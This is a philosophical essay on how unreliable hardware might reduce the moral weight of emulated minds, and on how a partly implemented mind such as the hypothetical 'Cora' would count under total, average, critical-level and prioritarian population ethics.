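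The forum post *Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena* makes a related argument about thickness. Suppose two flat computers are stuck together face to face to make one computer, twice as thick, running one program. If it contained two people, it would order two dinners, but it orders one. It also weighs its own interests against other people's exactly as a thin computer does. The post concludes that the thick computer has no more experience than the thin one. Similarly, the burned woman on noisy gates would ask for one painkiller, not 0.98 of one, and would give up just as much to get it as she would on reliable gates.

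This argument seems to prove too much. On a lucky run, a computer whose gates all tossed coins would also output a request for one painkiller, so by this test it would contain a whole mind too. Tomasik might accept that, but most computationalists would not. His criterion has a similar weakness, which he partly acknowledged in 2016. Under it, every version of a mind gets equal weight, but we first have to decide which physical processes are versions of that mind. Someone who thinks the noisy computer contains only part of the woman's mind will say the criterion doesn't apply.

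According to the last alternative, the woman either feels the burn or doesn't, and bad gates make it less likely that she does. An 85 per cent chance of pain makes sense even to someone who finds 0.85 of a pain unintelligible. This view also requires no special theory of moral weight, because we already discount harms that may not happen.

### 0.85 of a mind or an 85 per cent chance of one

An 85 per cent chance of a whole burn has the same expected value as the certainty of 0.85 of a burn. If a whole burn has a value of −100, both have an expected value of 0.85 × (−100), or −85. A doctor who cares only about expected value can therefore treat both patients alike.

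She will treat them differently if she is risk-averse, meaning that she prefers a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss. Suppose she takes the badness of suffering to grow with its square, so 100 units of pain are four times as bad as 50. The certain 0.85 of a burn, or 85 units, then has a badness of 85², or 7,225. The gamble has an average badness of 0.85 × 100², or 8,500, which is as bad as about 92 units of certain pain, so if she can help only one patient, she should help the one who might be in full pain.

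A different kind of caution leads to the opposite choice. Someone who mainly wants nobody to suffer at all would help the patient with 0.85 of a mind, because that patient is certain to feel some pain, while the other has a 15 per cent chance of feeling nothing.

The two also differ in what we could gain from research. Suppose moving an emulation to hardware where it feels no pain would be as bad as 50 units of suffering. If we know that the emulation has 0.85 of a burn, we should move it, and more research would not change that. If it has an 85 per cent chance of a whole burn, a perfect test for consciousness would show in 15 per cent of cases that the move was unnecessary. The average loss from moving it would fall from 50 units to 42.5, so the test would be worth up to 7.5 units.

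The source of the 85 per cent also matters. It could be the physical chance that the computer gets through a moment without an error, with a whole moment of pain occurring whenever it does. A hundred independent moments would then include about 85 moments of pain, usually within roughly four either way. Over a long burn, it would make little difference whether the 85 per cent was a degree or a probability. But the 85 per cent could instead be our confidence in a theory on which noisy computers have minds. In that case, either all hundred moments contain pain or none do, and a longer burn does not reduce the risk.

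### Four test cases

The rules give different answers about particular choices. In the table below, we assume that every run is lucky, so errors never change what anyone feels. We set the threshold at one error in ten operations and use the same formulas for the two curves that gave the woman's pain weights of 0.9996 and 0.92. For the probability row, we assume that our confidence in an emulation's pain happens to follow the straight line.

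| Rule | Perfect machine against the woman's lucky one | One perfect machine against two half-reliable ones | Weight of the torturer's victim after he adds noise | Ageing brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 against 0.98 | 1 against 1 | 0.5 | 0.99, then 0.98 |
| Threshold | 1 against 1 | 1 against 0 | 0 | 1 throughout |
| Curve, flat at first | 1 against 0.9996 | 1 against 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.9999, then 0.9996 |
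| Curve, steep at first | 1 against 0.92 | 1 against 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.95, then 0.92 |
| Felt changes only | 1 against 1 | 1 against 2 | 1 | 1 throughout |
| Lower probability | 1 against a 98 per cent chance of 1 | 1 against two 50 per cent chances of 1 | 50 per cent chance of 1 | 1 throughout |

In the first case, the same burn occurs on a perfect machine and on the woman's machine, and a doctor has one dose of a drug that stops pain in emulations. If moral weight falls in proportion to the error rate, she should treat the emulation on the perfect machine. The discount is so small that it would only break ties, and many people would rather toss a coin. Their reluctance is some evidence against any discount for the quantity of experience, but it is weak evidence because we have no practice in judging differences that nobody can feel.

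The second case compares pains on two half-reliable machines with one pain on a perfect machine. A half-reliable machine has gates that err 25 per cent of the time, halfway between perfect gates and coin tosses. If moral weight falls in a straight line as the error rate rises, the two pains together matter exactly as much as the one. If only felt changes count, they matter twice as much, and with a threshold at 10 per cent they don't matter at all. The pair matters more under the flat curve, and the single machine matters more under the steep one. Nobody knows how to determine the curve's shape, so it could hardly be the basis for a decision about real people.

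Treating reliability as the probability of pain rather than the amount also gives a tie here, but only on average. If our doubt is about the theory, either both half-reliable machines contain pain or neither does. A risk-averse doctor would then help the pair, because that leaves one certain pain instead of an even chance of two or none.

In the third case, a torturer is about to burn an emulation running on a perfect computer. He learns that a court will sentence him according to the weight of the pain he causes, so he first raises the error rate of the gates to 25 per cent. By luck, the run goes exactly as it would have without the change. Under the straight-line rule he has done half the harm, although his victim got no relief and screamed just as loudly.

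The defender of the discount has a fair reply to the suspicion that this is fraud. If the torturer had two identical emulations and painlessly shut one down before burning the other, the remaining victim would get no relief either, but there would be one burn instead of two. If Bostrom is right that fractional amounts of experience work the same way, adding noise also prevents some of the pain. The torturer may be just as wicked as before, but the court can punish him for that without exaggerating the harm.

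The reply works only if we already accept fractional amounts, and even then a court would have practical reasons to ignore the discount. With the discount, people could reduce their legal penalty for mistreating emulations by running them on cheap, noisy hardware. A threshold would be worse, since a torturer who raised his gates' error rate just past it would have committed no crime against anyone. Bostrom and Shulman propose a principle of non-discrimination, which says that two beings that function alike and have the same experiences should not differ in moral status merely because they run on different hardware. The principle doesn't strictly rule out the discount, because someone could say that a smaller quantity of experience is not the same experience. But they think its most important purpose is to stop digital minds from becoming an abused lower caste, and a discount that owners could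 adjust by changing the hardware would undermine that purpose.

The discount has an equally odd consequence for happy emulations. Replacing a happy emulation's noisy gates with perfect ones would do some good, even if the gates had never caused a visible error and the emulation would never notice the change. A charity might therefore have to choose between funding that upgrade and curing somebody's headache.

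In the fourth case, a woman's neurons give a wrong output once in 200 operations when she is thirty, and once in 100 when she is eighty. She burns her hand at both ages, and the pain feels the same. On the straight line, the weight of her pain falls from 0.99 at thirty to 0.98 at eighty. On the steep curve, the drop is about three times as large. Few people would accept even the smaller drop as a reason to give her less morphine at eighty.

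A defender could answer that errors should not be counted at the level of single neurons. Shiller notes that brains are massively parallel and prone to random firing, and that making one neuron fire will not usually change the behaviour of the whole. Programs are much more fragile, since one altered bit in their instructions can stop them working. He suggests that this kind of fragility might count against the view that a system implements a mind, although he is unsure how much most such constraints matter. If he is right, an error-free but fragile computer might implement a mind less fully than an old brain full of noisy neurons, and error rates alone would be a poor guide to moral weight.

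The problem remains if we count errors at a higher level, such as whole thoughts. A man with dementia may have thoughts that often break off or go astray. Suppose that on one afternoon he has a lucky run in which everything works, and he burns his hand and feels it as he would have at thirty. Reducing moral weight in proportion to his error rate could still remove much of the weight of his pain, which seems plainly wrong.

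The defender might instead treat the noise as part of the program. Shiller allows a functional organisation to specify probabilities instead of fixed transitions, so an old brain could fully implement its own noisy organisation. But a noisy emulation can do the same. If this protects the moral weight of the man with dementia, it should presumably protect the burned woman's too.

Using error rates to adjust our confidence that a system feels pain handles the case of old people better than reducing moral weight in proportion, because nobody doubts that old people feel pain. Our evidence about human brains comes from brains that were already noisy. We have no comparable evidence about computers, so more noise in a computer could reasonably make us less confident that it feels pain.

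### Counting the same fault twice

Errors occur on most runs, and they can shorten the emulation's life or make it duller. An assessment of the emulation's welfare will already include these losses, so also reducing its moral weight for unreliability could count them twice.

Suppose an emulation would live for 80 years on a perfect computer, with one unit of welfare a year. On a noisy computer, errors dull its pleasures, reducing its welfare to 0.75 units a year, and end its life after 40 years. Its lifetime welfare is then 40 × 0.75, or 30 units, instead of 80. Halving this total because the computer had only an even chance of running for 40 years without a crash would give 15, which is too low. The 30 units already exclude the 40 years lost to the crash, and the risk of an earlier crash did not reduce the emulation's welfare in the years it lived.

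A discount for the degree of implementation would avoid double counting if it reflected only how fully the machine ran the mind during those 40 years. With the woman's gates and the straight line, it would reduce the total from 30 to 29.4. The discount should therefore use the reliability of single steps and apply to each moment of experience that occurred. A measure that includes the chance of finishing a long run would count the shortened life a second time.

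The same issue applies to the dulled pleasures. Anyone who scores them at 0.75 because they feel weaker should not also treat that weakness as evidence of a lower quantity. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value* raises a similar question about whether turning attention away from a pain changes its value other than by making it feel less intense. An assessment of unreliability should likewise separate its effect on the feeling from any other effect it may have on value.

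*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes views that allow another discount, because they treat moral status as an overall multiplier, separate from the strength of a being's interests. Someone who held such a view could reduce the woman's moral weight once because her pain is duller, again because there is less of it, and a third time because her status is lower. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses a "degree of mindedness" based on traits such as stable goals, intelligence and a coherent personality. Errors would lower an emulation's score only if they affected these traits, for example by damaging its personality.

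Probability and degree can also overlap. Suppose a doctor is 40 per cent confident that the right trace is enough for a whole pain, 40 per cent confident that a particular noisy machine produces 0.85 of a pain, and 20 per cent confident that it produces none. She might say that there is an 80 per cent chance of some pain and multiply by 0.85, which gives 0.68. But this applies the discount even if the trace is enough, when there should be no discount. The correct calculation takes each possibility separately:

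0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.74

### Faults that never occurred

On a lucky run, nothing is lost, so the discount can't count losses twice. But it still seems to penalise the woman for faults that never happened. If a patient's pacemaker could fail at any beat but never does, his toothache matters as much as anyone else's. It seems unfair to give the woman's burn less weight because her gates might have failed.

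Bostrom can reply that reliability is part of what it is to run a computation. A system with no reliability produces a sequence of chance patterns that only looks like a computation. The discount would then reflect a present property of the woman's gates, like the fragility of a glass that nobody ever drops. The pacemaker is different because it keeps the patient alive but does not run the computation that produces his toothache. By the same reasoning, we should ignore a particle device that sits beside a sound gate and never fires, and count only noise in the gate itself.

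Some moral theories give weight to what could have happened. According to Bostrom and Shulman, Shelly Kagan holds that a severely cognitively disabled human has a higher moral status than an animal with similar mental abilities, because the process that created the human could easily have produced someone with typical abilities. They mention this view as a possible exception to their principle of non-discrimination. Kagan uses a nearby possibility to raise a being's status, though, and it is harder to accept reducing the woman's moral weight because her computer nearly went wrong. By Kagan's reasoning, her closeness to a perfectly run mind might even count in her favour.

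Bostrom's reply shows how unused possibilities could affect the amount of pain without penalising anyone. But it supports a requirement for some reliability more clearly than it supports a proportional discount. A bridge has to be fairly strong to count as a bridge, though nobody could say exactly how strong, and one that can carry forty lorries is not twice as much of a bridge as one that can carry twenty. If reliability works like that, the woman's pain could keep its full moral weight over a wide range of error rates and lose it gradually only when her gates' outputs were nearly random.

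## Counting partly implemented minds in population ethics

Suppose unreliable hardware can leave someone with a fraction of a mind, though this remains doubtful, and that an emulation called Cora counts as half a mind. By luck, her hardware never fails during her life, so her life feels exactly as it would on a perfect computer. Population ethics, which compares outcomes containing different numbers of people, has several rules for judging how good a world with Cora in it is, and her fraction enters each of them differently.

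Cora shares her world with two fully implemented minds, Ana and Ben. Ana's life has a welfare of 16 and Ben's has 4. Cora's has 9, judged by how it feels to her. These figures are invented, and any calculations that use them are illustrative.

The closest published treatment is a discussion of mice in Tarsney and Thomas's *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2024), which describes a world by how many subjects live at each level of welfare. Some readers of the paper suggested that a mouse might count as only a fiftieth of a subject. Tarsney and Thomas note that their formulas allow this, because the number of subjects at a level need not be whole. By the same method, Cora's world has half a subject at a welfare of 9.

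### Half a good life or a whole dull one

The total view ranks populations by the sum of their welfare. Ana and Ben have 20 between them, and Cora adds 0.5 × 9, or 4.5, for a total of 24.5. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes a similar calculation for animals, in which "status-adjusted welfare" is an animal's welfare weighted by its moral status.

The total would also be 24.5 if Cora were a whole mind with a duller life, worth only 4.5. These are very different situations, but the total view gives them the same value. Other theories separate them:

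| Theory | Ana and Ben alone | Plus half a mind at 9 | Plus a whole mind at 4.5 | Plus a whole mind at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 20 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 29 |
| Average | 10 | 9.8 | 8.17 | 9.67 |
| Critical level of 5 | 10 | 12 | 9.5 | 14 |
| Priority to the worse off | 6 | 7.5 | 8.12 | 9 |

It is easy to put the fraction in the wrong place and get the third column of numbers when we wanted the second.

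### Averages

The average view ranks populations by their average welfare. If Cora is half a mind, the population is 2.5, and the average is

(16 + 4 + 0.5 × 9) / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 9.8

If we halve Cora's welfare but still divide by three, the average is 8.17, so half of Cora lowers it much further than a whole person with the same life would. The error grows as the fraction shrinks. With a hundredth of a mind the average is 6.7, and with none at all it is 6.67, which means that a computer running nobody would lower the average by a third.

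In a miserable world, the same mistake makes extra suffering look like an improvement. If Ana and Ben both had a welfare of −10, adding half a mind at −15 and dividing by three would raise the average to −9.17, although the newcomer is worse off than either of them. Dividing by 2.5 instead would lower the average to −11.

Tarsney and Thomas apply their fractions to the size of the population too. They estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs went extinct, and that counting each as a fiftieth of a subject would reduce this number to about 10¹⁶. They also mention the objection that unequal weights go against equal consideration for all. The objection seems weaker in Cora's case. She gets a weight of a half because, by assumption, there is only half as much of her, whereas a weight of a fiftieth discounts the interests of a mouse, which is one whole animal.

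### Critical levels

On the total view, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent lives. Critical-level theories avoid this result, known as the repugnant conclusion, by subtracting a fixed amount of welfare for each life. With a critical level of 5, Ana contributes 11 and Ben contributes −1. Cora contributes

0.5 × (9 − 5) = 2

If we halved her welfare but subtracted the full critical level, she would contribute 4.5 − 5, or −0.5. Her existence would then make the world worse, although a whole person with the same life would make it better. Two such half minds would contribute −1 in total, while one whole mind contributes 4.

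Someone might defend the unscaled level as a deliberate choice to give half minds a critical level of their own, since 0.5 × 9 − 5 equals 0.5 × (9 − 10). Cato and Ishida (2022), in *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels*, examine theories in which the level differs between species. They prove that if the level is lower for humans than for animals, adding one human whose life is not worth living can be better than adding any sufficiently large number of animals whose lives are worth living. They call this the animal sadistic conclusion. An unscaled level would put half minds in the animals' position. One whole mind at −1 would contribute −6, and thirteen half minds with lives like Cora's would contribute −6.5, so adding the single bad life would be better.

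Any positive critical level, even a uniform one, leads to some result of this kind. But with a uniform level of 5, only good lives with welfare below 5 lose out, and Cora's welfare is well above that. There is also no obvious reason to give half minds a special level. Writers who set different levels for humans and animals have appealed to differences in ability, such as whether a creature can care about its own past and future, but Cora can do this as well as Ana can.

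Forgetting to scale the critical level is the same mistake as forgetting to change the denominator of the average. Tarsney and Thomas prove that when our choice leaves a large enough population unaffected, the average view agrees with a critical-level view whose level is that population's average welfare. Suppose N unaffected people have an average welfare of 5. If we count Cora as half a subject, adding her changes the average by 2/(N + 0.5). If we halve only her welfare, adding her changes it by −0.5/(N + 1). The numerators, 2 and −0.5, are the two contributions we just calculated.

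### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarians hold that a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, as Arneson, in *Prioritarianism*, explains. A simple way to express this is to add up the square roots of people's welfare, since a square root rises more slowly as welfare increases. Ana contributes 4 and Ben contributes 2. (The square root is only for convenience, and it doesn't work for negative welfare.)

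We can apply Cora's fraction before taking the square root, which gives √4.5, or about 2.12. Or we can apply it afterwards, which gives 0.5 × 3, or 1.5. The order can change whom we should help. Suppose a single treatment could raise Ben's welfare from 4 to 16 or Cora's from 9 to 36.

| Rule | Value of helping Ben | Value of helping Cora | Whom to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 12 | 13.5 | Cora |
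| Priority, fraction applied before | 2 | 2.12 | Cora |
| Priority, fraction applied after | 2 | 1.5 | Ben |

Applying the fraction first treats Cora as if her welfare were 4.5, almost as low as Ben's, and gives her extra priority for a hardship she doesn't feel. If her experience is unchanged, as Bostrom holds, her welfare is 9, so we should work out her priority at 9 and halve the result. Tarsney and Thomas's formula implies this order, because it weights each level of welfare first and then multiplies by the number of subjects at that level. The other order would suit an emulation whose errors had dulled her pleasures so much that her life was worth only 4.5 to her.

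Applying the fraction first also favors splitting minds up. A hundred emulations, each with a welfare of 9 and counting as a hundredth of a mind, would contribute 30 in total, ten times as much as one whole mind with the same welfare. If we apply the fraction afterwards, they contribute 3, the same as the whole mind.

Shelly Kagan's chapter *Hierarchy and the Value of Outcomes* defends a comparable position about animals, that an animal has a weaker distributive claim than a person at the same level of well-being because its status is lower. Kagan only sketches the position, and he points out problems for the version that gives priority to the worse off.

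### Half a subject or a subject with half the experience

These calculations assume that Cora is half a subject. Someone could reply that she is one whole subject with half the usual quantity of every experience. Her welfare would then be 4.5, and the numbers for a whole mind at 4.5 would be correct.

Bostrom tentatively suggests that subjects, like experiences, come in fractions. The best reason to accept this is that it avoids a sudden jump in the number of subjects. If an emulation with a millionth of an experience counted as one whole subject, she would add a whole person to the denominator of the average, but she would add nothing once the fraction reached zero. Bostrom's argument for fractions began by rejecting such jumps.

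Even so, a population of "2.5" can mislead. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine an AI system of an orbiting computer and 200 robots, connected so that it falls somewhere between one subject and 201. They warn that calling it 101 subjects would make it seem too much like 101 ordinary people. Cora's world likewise contains three individuals who make plans and ask for things, and any sum that starts from 2.5 leaves this out. If the number of subjects is indeterminate, we may have no single number to start from.

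### Minds that share an experience

Whole numbers also seem wrong when two minds overlap, and philosophers have given this case more attention. The Global Priorities Institute's open questions include how to weigh the number of subjects who have an experience against the number of experiences.

Suppose a neural link gives two friends a single shared sensation from one hand, and somebody hits that hand with a hammer. Two people are in severe pain, so it seems natural to count the pain twice. But always counting by subject gives strange results when the subjects overlap almost completely. Some philosophers think a person's body contains a vast number of overlapping subjects, such as the whole brain and the brain without one particular cell. A larger person would then contain more of these subjects, but hitting his hand is surely no worse for that reason.

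In a similar pair of examples, Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine two aliens with a million experiences each. If the aliens share only the faint sound of a motor, they are plausibly two subjects. If they share a million experiences and differ only in a green dot and a red dot at the edge of vision, they are plausibly one slightly disunified subject.

One published solution counts each experience once, but locates most of its value in what it contributes to the rest of a person's mind. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins whose brains are joined, seem to share the taste of ketchup, which Krista likes and Tatiana doesn't. The taste itself is neither good nor bad, but Krista has her own enjoyment of it and Tatiana her own disgust. Similarly, the friends share the sensation of the hammer blow, but each has her own distress about it.

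This solution can produce totals that resemble fractional counts, although its defenders don't put numbers on it. Suppose the shared sensation has a disvalue of 2 in itself and causes each friend a further 8 of distress. The total is 2 + 8 + 8 = 18, compared with 20 for two unconnected people, so the friends' pain is as bad as 1.8 separate pains. If they shared 9.9 of the 10 units, the total would be 10.1, barely more than the 10 for one person.

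The comparison with Cora holds only to a limited extent, because the friends' 1.8 comes from adding up whole experiences, some of which have two owners, while none of Cora's experiences is whole or shared. The figure for two overlapping minds also lies between one and two, so it never requires less than one subject. Cora's pain has the same place in her mental life as it would on perfect hardware, where it would cause the same fear and interrupt the same plans. Her fraction applies equally to the pain and to everything around it, so it doesn't help to say that an experience gets its value from the rest of a person's mind.

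What the two cases do have in common is that we must decide whether to count subjects or experiences before we can calculate anything.

### Can half a mind hold a claim?

Rights are harder to divide than welfare. If Ana promises ten pounds to Cora, whose mind is only partly implemented, Ana still owes her the full ten pounds. Likewise, if Cora has a right to the truth, she has a right to all of it.

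The strength of a right is easier to scale. Rethink Priorities contrasts unitarians such as Peter Singer, who deny that there are degrees of moral status, with hierarchical thinkers such as Kagan, who accept them. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person only to save at least a thousand others. On a hierarchical view that scales rights in proportion to moral status, it would be permissible to kill Cora to save five hundred. But this treats her as a whole individual with a weaker right. If Bostrom is correct, it would be more accurate to say there is half an individual with a full-strength right, and it is unclear what that would permit.

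Some moral theories avoid the problem by comparing individuals' complaints one pair at a time and siding with whoever has the strongest, rather than adding people's claims together. If Cora's burn is as painful to her as Ana's is to Ana, their complaints are equally strong. On such a theory, a second sufferer doesn't strengthen the first one's complaint, so it is hard to see why half a sufferer should have a weaker complaint.

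### Repairing the hardware

Suppose an engineer replaces Cora's gates with perfect ones, so that she becomes a whole mind with a welfare of 9. On the total view, this change is worth 4.5. On the average view, it makes things slightly worse, because Cora's welfare is below the average and she now counts for more in it.

Person-affecting views hold that a change can be better only if it is better for someone. According to these views, creating a happy person usually does no good, because nobody would have missed out otherwise. So whether the repair has any value depends on whether it benefits Cora or creates more of her.

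Bostrom's comparison of fractions with copies suggests that repairing Cora counts as creation. Ana gains nothing if someone makes a perfect copy of her in another building, and by analogy Cora gains nothing from the repair, since her life feels no better afterwards. A critic could reply that copying Ana produces somebody else, while the repair leaves only Cora, so any good it does must be good for her. This reply works if Cora was a whole subject all along and the repair raised her welfare from 4.5 to 9, but not if she was half a subject, because the welfare of the half that already existed stays at 9.

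The distinction matters when the engineer can either repair the gates or leave them alone and double the welfare of Cora's life from 9 to 18. If she is half a subject, total welfare is 29 either way. Average welfare favors the better life, at 11.6 against 9.67 for the repair, and so does a critical level of 5, at 16.5 against 14. Summing the square roots of welfare, which gives priority to the worse off, favors the repair by 9 to 8.12. On a person-affecting view, only the better life clearly benefits anyone.

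If an emulation is in constant misery, a repair that creates more of her would be bad. The Global Priorities Institute calls it natural to assume that we have moral reasons to spare individuals from being born into lives not worth living. Many people who see no duty to create happy lives accept this assumption, and by the same reasoning they should object to completing a miserable half-implemented mind.

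Repairs halfway through a life create another difficulty, because these theories usually count whole lives. Suppose Cora lives for 80 years and the engineer repairs her computer after 40, with 3 units of her welfare coming before the repair and 6 after it. Weighting each period separately makes her life worth 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 6, or 7.5. Counting her as three quarters of a mind throughout would give 0.75 × 9, or 6.75, which is less accurate because it ignores when her welfare occurred. Tarsney and Thomas mention a similar approach, which counts stages of lives instead of complete lives, as a reason for giving short-lived animals less weight.

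Real repairs would also prevent future errors. If an emulation's memories would otherwise decay, she has an ordinary interest in more reliable gates, whatever fraction of a mind she is.
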